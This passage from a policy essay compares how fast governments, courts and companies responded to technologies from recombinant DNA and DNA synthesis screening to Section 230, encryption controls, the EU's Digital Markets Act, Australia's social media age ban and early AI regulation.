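Scientists also had a financial reason to comply. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold support from anyone who ignored its advice. Doing so might gain a scientist a few months on rivals but lose them years of grants. This threat backed the guidelines more clearly than the pause, because the NIH had no rules to enforce in 1974. But scientists were already used to taking guidance from NIH committees and could guess that those committees would review their next application. Nobody tested the threat, so it is impossible to tell how much scientists held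 back because of it and how much out of professional duty.

Members of Congress proposed several bills to put controls on recombinant DNA into law, but none passed. Local government sometimes moved faster. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked for its own pause in the riskier experiments in July 1976 and passed an ordinance in February 1977.

### What Asilomar left out

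The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response to recombinant DNA "remarkably swift", but it was swift only in dealing with laboratory accidents. The Asilomar conference's organisers kept biological weapons and changes to human genes off the agenda. The guidelines at first banned the outdoor release of altered organisms, which postponed deciding how to assess such releases.

Asilomar also did not settle who would own the technique or how to control its commercial use. Stanford had applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. The NIH's main means of enforcement was withholding funding, which did not work on companies that took none. Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines anyway, but they could have changed their minds.

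### How did courts open the way and then block it?

The courts made biotechnology more attractive to business before they hindered it. In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil. He had made it by moving natural rings of DNA between bacteria, without using the new recombinant DNA technique. The Patent Office agreed to patent the process but not a living thing.

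In June 1980, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an inventor could patent a living organism he had made. The patent statute covered any new "manufacture" or "composition of matter", and the majority saw no reason to exclude bacteria. Opponents of the patent had warned about the dangers of genetic engineering. The majority answered that Congress should weigh those dangers and that refusing patents would not stop the research.

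The dissenters also wanted to leave the matter to Congress, which had passed special laws for new plant varieties in 1930 and 1970. The two sides disagreed about whether inventors could have patents until Congress acted. The majority said they could, and Congress did not overturn the ruling. The statute's broad wording let the Court settle the question without new legislation, but the ruling still came eight years after Chakrabarty applied for his patent. Genentech first sold shares to the public four months after the ruling, and their price more than doubled on the first day, though investors had other reasons to be excited.

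The court blocked a field test planned by scientists at the University of California, who wanted to spray crops with bacteria they had altered to make the plants more resistant to frost. The NIH, which by then could make exceptions to its ban on outdoor releases, approved the test in 1983. That September, the Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other opponents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the same law that a court had found the Atomic Energy Commission to have violated in the Calvert Cliffs case.

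The case was fairly simple because all the parties agreed on the main fact, that the NIH had approved the test without any document assessing its effect on the environment (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1984). On 16 May 1984, eight months after the suit began, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a preliminary injunction against the test and against NIH approval of other releases.

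On 27 February 1985 the appeals court lifted the general ban but kept the California test on hold until the NIH had assessed it, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. In June the district court refused to stop the NIH from reviewing private companies' proposals. It added that the NIH did not have to review them, so a company could release an organism without the approval that a university needed.

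The judges had found the NIH's review inadequate, but had not found the bacteria dangerous. By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also requiring permits, because it regarded the bacteria as a pesticide. Rifkin's group also sued over a permit the EPA gave a company for a similar test, but a court upheld the permit in March 1986, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The EPA suspended the permit soon afterwards, when it learned that the company had already tested the bacteria on trees on its roof. The first authorised releases took place in April 1987, about three years after the injunction, and the lawsuit explains only part of that delay.

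The dispute showed that nobody was clearly in charge of releases. The White House published a draft of the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology at the end of 1984 and the final version in June 1986. The framework divided products among existing agencies without creating any new law. The EPA dealt with microbes used as pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration with drugs and food, and the Department of Agriculture with plants that might become pests. The final version came 18 months after the draft and 12 years after the scientists' letter.

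### Two quick responses by the state

Britain passed a law against reproductive cloning in November and December 2001. A 1990 statute already required a licence to create or use a human embryo, and the licensing authority would not have approved cloning a baby. But the statute described an embryo as the result of fertilisation, and cloning skips fertilisation, instead replacing the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary cell. An anti-abortion group argued in the High Court that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the law, and on 15 November the judge agreed.

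The group wanted to embarrass the government into stricter legislation. The government responded with the very short Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation.

This was easy because ministers had already promised a ban, almost nobody in Parliament wanted to defend cloned babies, and the offence took one sentence to describe. Parliament left the harder subject of cloning embryos for research to the existing law and the courts. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2002, and the country's highest court confirmed in 2003 that the 1990 statute had covered cloned embryos all along. The new Act may therefore have been unnecessary, but it did little harm, and Parliament could not have known how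 the appeal would go.

The explicit ban came almost five years after scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Measuring the delay from then would be unfair, because until the ruling most people thought the old law was enough.

Chinese authorities had to respond to embryo gene editing after the harm was done. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese health rules from 2003 already forbade this, but no criminal law specifically did. Officials ordered an investigation within days and stopped He's work. In December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine without a licence.

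China's legislature then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. That took 27 months from the announcement, about as long as it takes to make a large American rule. The government had acted sooner by using a general law against unlicensed doctors, much as an American court might have done.

At an international summit in December 2015, leading researchers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Their statement did not stop He Jiankui, who had taken leave from his university and, according to Chinese investigators, raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. This is the clearest contrast with 1974. Many more laboratories could edit genes by then, and a scientist who hid his work from his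 funders and colleagues had less to fear from them. The norm may have deterred others, but even a norm that stops nearly everyone is not enough when a single violation cannot be undone.

### Why did Europe take ten years to change its crop rules?

The European Union passed its main law on releasing genetically modified organisms in 2001. The law exempted plants altered with radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, because people had grown such plants safely for a long time. Gene editing can cause similar mutations at a chosen place in the genome. In July 2018, 21 months after a French court asked for a ruling, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the exemption did not cover newer methods such as gene editing. Breeders would therefore need full approval for a gene-edited plant, even if chance or radiation could have produced the same change.

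The court could interpret the old exemption, but only legislation could create a new category for low-risk plants. The European Commission spent almost five years on studies and consultation before proposing legislation on 5 July 2023. The Council and the European Parliament then argued about sustainability and patents on plants (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques*, 2026). The Council adopted its text in spring 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 17 June (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026).

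The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028 (Shaw, 2026). It creates two categories of plants. The *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains that category 1 plants, which are equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones, are exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms once officials have verified that they qualify. Category 2 plants still need authorisation. The European Commission only began collecting evidence on 31 August 2026 for some of the detailed rules that the system needs to operate.

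| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Court ruling to Commission proposal | 4 years 11 months |
| Proposal to the Parliament's approval | 2 years 11 months |
| Approval to application | 2 years 1 month |
| Total | Just under 10 years |

The law took 35 months from proposal to approval, slightly less than the 39-month average for EU laws that went to a second reading in the 2019–2024 term. Statistics on EU legislation would make it look fairly ordinary because they leave out the five years before the proposal and the two years after approval.

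The public was still protected while politicians argued, because the court had put gene-edited plants under strict rules that stayed in place. The delay hurt breeders, and farmers who might have wanted the crops. People who think the new law exempts too much would see the delay as a benefit.

### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA?

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Someone could use this service to make part of a dangerous virus. To try to prevent this, the companies screen orders by comparing each one with the genes of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is.

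The danger became widely known in 2002, when scientists in New York State reported that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA without using any live virus. A few companies were already screening DNA orders or soon began to. Congress acted early on smallpox, making its unauthorised synthesis a crime in December 2004, when this was still very difficult (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). But the law's definition covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Two years later, an official advisory board recommended repealing the law.

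In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a tiny, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. DNA manufacturers formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent badly designed regulation. In December the same advisory board told the US government to require common screening standards and to make federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them.

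The industry had trouble agreeing on its own standards. One group of firms wanted human experts to examine suspicious orders. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a purely automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would choose and keep updating. The automatic check would be faster and cheaper than expert review but less thorough. Critics attacked the proposal, and the two firms withdrew it within months.

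The cost problem behind this quarrel remained. Suppose a company sells a gene of 1,000 DNA letters at $1 a letter, and having an expert check a flagged order costs $60. The check costs 6% of the $1,000 price. If competition cuts the price to 10 cents a letter, the same check costs 60% of the price. A company that skips the check can then undercut one that does it, unless customers or the law make both of them screen.

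On 19 November 2009 five firms, including the two that had wanted the cheaper check, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a protocol that required human review. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) eight days later and the final version in October 2010. Industry had been screening for years before the government issued any guidance, but industry and government had detailed standards ready at almost the same time. Both standards were voluntary, but a 2015 report found that companies widely followed the government's version.

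Keeping the standards up to date took longer than writing them:

| | Industry consortium | US government |
|---|---|---|
| First detailed standard | November 2009 | Draft November 2009, final October 2010 |
| First major revision | November 2017 | October 2023 |
| First requirement to buy only from companies that screen | None | April 2024, replaced November 2026 |

The government had promised to review its guidance regularly. It held some meetings in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, but the review then lapsed until August 2020. The new version, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), came 13 years after the first and extended the advice to users of the DNA. Soft law may be easier to revise than a binding rule, but revising it still depends on officials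 carrying out the review.

A requirement took longer still. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would make recipients of federal money for life sciences research buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. The framework covered much of the market, since about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within about three months, which left its status in doubt.

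The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it much stronger than the policy it replaced. Suppliers will have to check every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a federal standards agency has tested. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to block any job the software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

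The policy relies on the same condition on federal funding that made the NIH guidelines effective in 1976, and it has the same gap. A private laboratory without federal money can still buy from a company that does no screening, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the big suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A later president can also change the policy, as happened in 2025.

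Only Congress can require every American supplier to screen DNA orders. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. They see a surge of momentum, but most of the 18 were reports, letters and bills, and only the 2024 framework set a requirement for people buying DNA. Major manufacturers now support a law for the whole market, which would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for such a law in June 2026, in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills from both parties were still pending in November, almost 20 years after the advisory board first recommended mandatory standards. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a requirement for all sellers, with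 fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

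## Who governed the internet first?

The engineers who built the internet wrote its first rules. The US government paid for much of the early research but left the technical decisions to the engineers, who circulated proposals as open memos called Requests for Comments. In 1995 the government handed the network's main long-distance links to private companies. Vermeer thinks this may be the best example of governance led by the private sector, though the government lost some control. American officials once asked the engineers' standards body to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier, and it refused.

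Courts and legislatures became involved in the mid-1990s, as the public came online. Since then, they and private rule-makers have repeatedly reacted to one another. Those who controlled something essential to users or companies have usually acted fastest.

### How a libel ruling led to Section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service, used its Money Talk message board to accuse the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. Under American law, a publisher is generally liable for any libel it prints, while a bookshop is liable only for libels it knows or should know about. In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service that did not check users' posts, like a bookshop.

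Prodigy used software to screen posts, and its "Board Leaders" removed those that broke its guidelines. On 24 May 1995 (Digital Media Law Project), a New York trial court ruled that Prodigy was therefore a publisher. The judge stressed its "editorial control" (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far too many for its staff to read, so the ruling gave online services a reason to stop moderating altogether.

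Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a bill to undo the ruling, and it became law as Section 230 on 8 February 1996, less than nine months after the judge's decision. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

Congress could act this quickly partly because the text was short and a much larger bill, the Telecommunications Act, was already moving towards a vote. The same bill carried the Communications Decency Act, which Senator James Exon had introduced in February 1995 and which made it a crime to knowingly show minors indecent material online. According to EFF, a digital rights group, fears about pornography were enough to get Exon's measure through despite its vague wording. Congress passed both measures, although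 Cox says in *Section 230* that he and Wyden had first written theirs as a separate bill opposing Exon's.

Civil liberties groups sued over the indecency provisions on the day President Clinton signed them. A three-judge panel blocked most of them four months later, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997. Websites had no cheap way to tell adults from children, so a ban on showing indecent material to children would have silenced much that adults had a right to read. The case moved fast because Congress had provided for a special panel and a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, which most people who challenge a statute don't get.

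Section 230 has lasted 30 years. Courts soon read it broadly. In November 1997, a federal appeals court ruled that it protected AOL even after a victim had told the company about false posts. Congress did not narrow the protection significantly until 2018, when it made an exception for sex trafficking. By then, businesses had grown up under the law, much as Collingridge would have predicted. Brannon and Holmes (2024) write in *Section 230* that the effects of repealing it now are uncertain, because the First Amendment might still protect services from some claims, though probably from fewer than Section 230 does.

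*Technological Mad Libs* (2017), an essay in praise of judge-made law, argues that Section 230 wrote down principles the courts already followed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Prodigy ruling, but the courts might have corrected that mistake themselves. In 1999 New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy in a different libel case without relying on Section 230. That decision came more than four years after the first ruling and settled the law in only one state, so Congress was faster. It is harder to say whether Congress was also wiser to set so broad a rule in 1996, because few people could have guessed what online services would become.

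### Why is domain-name arbitration so fast?

Companies originally registered domain names on a first-come, first-served basis. In 1995 Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com, posted photographs of Pana, Illinois, there, and asked the camera company Panavision for $13,000. Panavision sued in May 1996 and won, but an appeals court did not uphold the ruling until April 1998.

A private procedure now deals with most disputes over trademarks in domain names in about two months. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, adopted it in 1999. A trademark owner files a complaint and pays a fee, the person who registered the name has 20 days to reply, and a panel of one or three experts decides the case from the documents. The owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the person who registered it has no legitimate interest in it, and that they registered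 and used it in bad faith. In the first case, the World Wrestling Federation complained on 2 December 1999 and won six weeks later, on 14 January 2000.

ICANN enforces the decisions through contracts. It accredits the companies that sell domain names in .com and similar domains, and those companies must make every customer accept the procedure. When a panel rules for the trademark owner, the company that sold the name changes the registration record. Nobody has to find the cybersquatter, who may live in another country under a false name, or persuade a foreign court to enforce an order.

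The procedure also saves time because panels rarely hear witnesses and cannot award damages, though they can cancel or transfer a name. It therefore suits blatant abuse better than honest disputes. The trademark owner chooses which approved organisation will hear the complaint, so those organisations have some reason to please trademark owners. A registrant who loses can go to court, so the company that sold the name waits ten business days before transferring it.

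The system originated partly with the US government, which controlled the central domain-name records at the time. In June 1998, the government asked for recommendations on trademark disputes. ICANN approved the procedure about 16 months later, which is quick for a rule that applies in every country but much longer than any single decision under it takes.

### How browser makers shut down a certificate company

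When a web browser connects securely to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate that confirms the site's identity. The browser accepts the certificate only if the company that issued it is on a list of trusted issuers. Browser and operating-system makers maintain these lists, and if they remove an issuer, its certificates become nearly worthless.

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, to create a false certificate for Google's websites. Someone then used it to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell the public. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the issuers Google used. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced within about a day that they would stop trusting DigiNotar. DigiNotar went bankrupt about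 three weeks later, on 20 September.

The browser makers acted very quickly once they recognized the problem, but that was about seven weeks after the certificate was created. A legal duty to report break-ins might have saved more time than an even faster decision. The browser makers at first exempted some Dutch government websites that used DigiNotar certificates, but withdrew the exemption within days, when the government itself lost confidence in the company.

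Browser makers find it harder to act against a large certificate issuer. In March 2017, Google proposed phasing out trust in certificates from Symantec, one of the biggest issuers, after finding that it had issued some improperly. The phase-out in Chrome took until October 2018 because a sudden cut-off would have broken many websites. DigiNotar was small enough to remove overnight, and its false certificates were already endangering people.

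### What happened after a court stopped Napster?

Napster, which launched in June 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. Record companies sued it that December and won an injunction the following July, but an appeals court suspended the injunction two days later. In February 2001 the appeals court agreed that Napster was probably liable and told the trial judge to narrow the injunction. Napster went offline in July 2001, about 19 months after the suit began.

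Napster had relied on a 1984 Supreme Court ruling in favor of Sony, which film studios had sued in 1976 over its home video recorder. *Technological Mad Libs* presents the ruling as proof that courts adapt well, because the studios went on to make a fortune from home video. The result was good, but a five-to-four vote after more than seven years is weak evidence that the process is reliable. The appeals court distinguished Napster from Sony because Napster could find and block infringing songs, whereas Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it.

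That control came from a central index on Napster's servers, which listed who had which songs. The index made Napster convenient, but it also meant the judge could have it shut down. Kazaa, Grokster and other replacements spread the index across their users' computers. Entertainment companies sued Grokster in October 2001 and lost in two courts. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a firm can be liable if it promotes its software as a tool for infringement. Grokster closed that November, but people who already had such programs could often keep using them.

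The record industry also began suing individual users in 2003. Convenient legal products seem to have changed users' habits more, first Apple's music shop, which opened in April 2003, and later subscription streaming. The lawsuits may still have helped indirectly, because record companies could hardly have sold licences for music that any company could legally give away.

Congress had acted before most of this. Under a 1998 copyright law, a company that hosts users' material can avoid damages if it meets certain conditions, including removing infringing items when the copyright owner complains. *Technological Mad Libs* says the sudden rise of YouTube made that law necessary, but YouTube did not exist until 2005. The law protected websites that hosted files and did little about programs like Grokster that had no central store of files to remove.

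### Why did controls on encryption fail?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government business in the United States. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reacted quickly by trying to stop the foundation from funding such research and invoking arms-export rules against a scientific symposium.

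Congress held hearings, and the NSA turned to negotiation. In 1979 the agency began talking openly with universities, which led to an agreement on limited security reviews of research. Vermeer credits the early success of the controls to this consensus. The consensus lasted only while few people outside government needed encryption.

For the next two decades the United States treated encryption products as munitions. A company could not freely export strong encryption unless it gave the authorities a way to obtain the keys, so many companies sold foreign customers a weaker version, often with a 40-bit key. Such a key has $2^{40}$ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student linked some 250 computers, tested about 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one in three and a half hours. Testing every key would have taken about 11 hours. Each extra bit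 doubles the number of possible keys, so testing every 128-bit key at the same rate would have taken $2^{88}$ times as long.

The controls then lost support. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software firms were losing sales to foreign rivals. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The same year a federal judge ruled, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that the code of an encryption program was speech under the First Amendment. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

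The state moved to control encryption faster than it did in most of the cases above, because the arms-export rules already existed. The controls failed because there was little the government could seize. The Atomic Energy Commission could own every plant that produced bomb material, but anyone could copy a program, and people abroad could read the same mathematics. Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users, who presumably worried the NSA most, could still get it.

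The controls also did lasting damage because designers had built the weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and some systems still supported it long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick web browsers and servers into using it. Investigators also linked the practice of weakening products for export to flaws found in 2023 in police and emergency radio equipment. Revising the rule took a few years once the case against it was clear, but repeal alone could not undo its effects.

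### From competition cases to duties set in advance

The European Commission opened its Google Shopping case in November 2010, after rivals complained that Google placed its own price-comparison service above theirs in search results. It brought the case under EU competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Because that standard is broad, the Commission had to define a market, show that Google dominated it and show that Google's conduct could harm competition. After several rounds of settlement talks failed, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

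The case therefore took almost 14 years, but Google had to change its conduct in 2017 while its appeal went on. Rivals had waited nearly seven years by then, and many thought the changes inadequate. A second case was also slow. The Commission fined Google in 2018 for making phone manufacturers pre-install its apps, and the final judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on 2 July 2026.

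The Digital Markets Act was meant to avoid such long cases. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers, and sets out in advance what they must and must not do. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, and it became law in September 2022. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

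One of those duties forbids a gatekeeper to favour its own services in search rankings, which is close to what Google Shopping was about. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken it. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also describes a second breach, over restrictions on app developers who wanted to tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The first breach allows an unusually direct comparison:

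| | Google Shopping | Search ranking under the Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | November 2010 | March 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | April 2015 | March 2025 |
| Decision | June 2017 | July 2026 |
| Time to decision | 79 months | 28 months |
| Fine | €2.42 billion | €460 million |

The newer decision took about a third as long, although the Commission had already spent years studying Google's search results. The new case was broader, covering hotels, transport and sports results as well as shopping. But 28 months is not fast when the law had already settled the main legal question. Google had 60 days to comply and could appeal. Several industry groups complained in their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published the same day, that it was still unclear how compliance would work.

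The Act changed some conduct within about two years without fines. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) reports that smaller browsers gained users once phones had to offer a choice of browser. Such a surge does not mean, though, that the dominant browser has lost much share. New app stores have appeared, and other messaging services can now connect to WhatsApp. More than 40 companies use the new rights to move personal data between services, and many users have refused to let gatekeepers combine their data.

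The Commission also reviewed its own work. It judged the Act fit for purpose but admitted that enforcement problems had slowed progress and that some gatekeepers had complied in ways that could delay or limit the Act's effect. By April 2026 it had opened seven investigations into breaches. Two had ended in fines for Apple and Meta, and one had closed after Apple changed its practices. The Google decisions later ended two of the four that were still open. EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, blames the gatekeepers' continued dominance on lax enforcement and political interference by the Commission.

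The Act's fastest tool may be the Commission's power to specify what a particular company must do. The Commission opened two proceedings to do this for Google in January 2026 and issued binding measures on 16 July, less than six months later. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that one set of measures gives rival AI services equal access to features of Android phones, and the other gives rival search engines access to data that only Google can collect at scale. How soon rivals benefit will depend on how Google carries out the measures.

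Court challenges have delayed the Digital Markets Act less than they might have. Apple challenged its designation as a gatekeeper for its app store and phone software, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge almost three years after the designation, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple had to follow the rules in the meantime.

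### Six years to replace a privacy law

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed to replace the EU's 1995 privacy directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a single set of rules for the whole EU. The European Parliament and governments reached final agreement in April 2016, 51 months later, and the regulation applied from 25 May 2018. The process took six years and four months, including two years for organisations to prepare.

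People had some protection while they waited for the GDPR. In 2010 a Spanish man complained that searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. In May 2014 the EU's highest court ruled under the 1995 data protection directive that people could ask search engines to remove such links if the information was out of date or irrelevant. Google put a request form online within about three weeks. The case took four years, but it gave people this right four years before the GDPR applied.

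The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and many firms rewrote their privacy policies before it took effect. Enforcement was slow in hard cases. On the day the law took effect, a campaign group called noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram got users' consent to process their data. The Irish regulator took the lead because Meta, which owns both, has its European headquarters in Dublin. It announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, and after regulators in other countries had pressed it to take a harder line.

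Apple changed the same industry in ten months. In June 2020 it announced that iPhone apps would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and it enforced the rule from April 2021. Meta estimated that the rule would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Apple could do this because it controls the phone's software and the only app store most iPhone owners use. Privacy was probably not its only motive, since it sells advertising too. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had applied the rule.

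### Has Australia's age limit worked?

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 shows that the speed at which a legislature passes a law may be a poor guide to how fast a technology comes under control. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, a Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment, and Parliament passed it on 29 November. The age limit took effect more than a year later, on 10 December 2025. It covers ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to about A$50 million, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty.

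The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children from having accounts. Parliament saved time by not specifying those steps, which was the difficult part. The online safety regulator, eSafety, published its guidance on 16 September 2025, almost ten months after the Act passed and less than three months before platforms had to comply.

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or out of use. The count also misses children who open new accounts.

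Surveys of the children themselves found a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from before the ban with those of about 1,000 children and parents surveyed again in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to eSafety's summary.

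Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. More than a third had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer had used software to disguise their location or got help from a parent. The children may not have admitted everything, but their answers suggest that weak checks by the platforms were a bigger problem than determined evasion.

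University of Newcastle researchers found much the same when they followed 408 adolescents until three months after the ban began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger groups too, the ban may have had somewhat more effect than a before-and-after comparison suggests. This is only weak evidence, because the groups differ in age and the sample is small.

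The ban may be changing what families think is normal. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer felt that those without it were missing out. If that continues, the ban's effect could grow even without better checks. There were also side effects. Children spent more time on messaging services and online games, and the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. The survey found little or no change in children's wellbeing. Three months is too short to expect much, and earlier research gives modest grounds for hoping for improvement. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that broad reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental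 health.

Parliament passed the original Act in eight days, but enforcement has been slower. In March 2026 eSafety named five platforms whose compliance worried it and moved towards penalties. To win in court, it must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means examining which steps were available, how well they work and what they cost. Its investigations were still under way when it published the survey. By June, 18 months after the Act passed, ministers wanted to add powers that eSafety needed to enforce it. The government said it would double the maximum penalty and let eSafety compel companies to show what they had done to keep children out, FBC News reports.

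## How quickly have governments, courts and markets responded to AI?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year Italy had blocked it and let it return, China had binding rules for such services, and President Biden had ordered American developers to report on their most powerful models. These responses were quick compared with those to earlier technologies. But by December 2026 President Trump had revoked Biden's order, the European Union had postponed the strictest part of its AI law, and the US Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Some of the clearest changes in companies' behavior came from lawsuits or from the companies themselves.

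The table gives the number of months from ChatGPT's release to each stage. A problem counts as recognised once officials have taken a first formal step, such as publishing a draft, or somebody has sued.

| Response | Problem recognised | Rule, settlement or policy adopted | Rule applied or conduct changed | Later revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 4 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Biden's executive order | 8 | 11 | 14 | 26 (revoked) |
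| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Before release | 18 | 32 | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Before release | 18 | 60 to 68 (planned) | 43 (postponed) |
| California's SB 53 | 14 | 34 | 37 | – |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | 21 | 33 | About 15 | – |
| Character.AI lawsuits | 23 | 37 | 36 | – |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Before release | 10 | 10 | 39 (weakened) |

In both court cases the company changed its conduct before the case ended. Measuring from ChatGPT's release fits some rows poorly. For example, the EU had proposed its AI Act 19 months earlier, and the copying at issue in *Bartz* began in 2021.

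### Which governments acted first?

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it on 28 April, after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The authority could act quickly because it applied an existing law, the GDPR. For the same reason, its order dealt only with privacy and the protection of children, not with what later models might be able to do.

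China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The regulator built on rules it had already written for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Between April and July it also softened the draft, dropping a three-month deadline for companies to retrain a model that produced banned material and exempting systems that the public cannot use.

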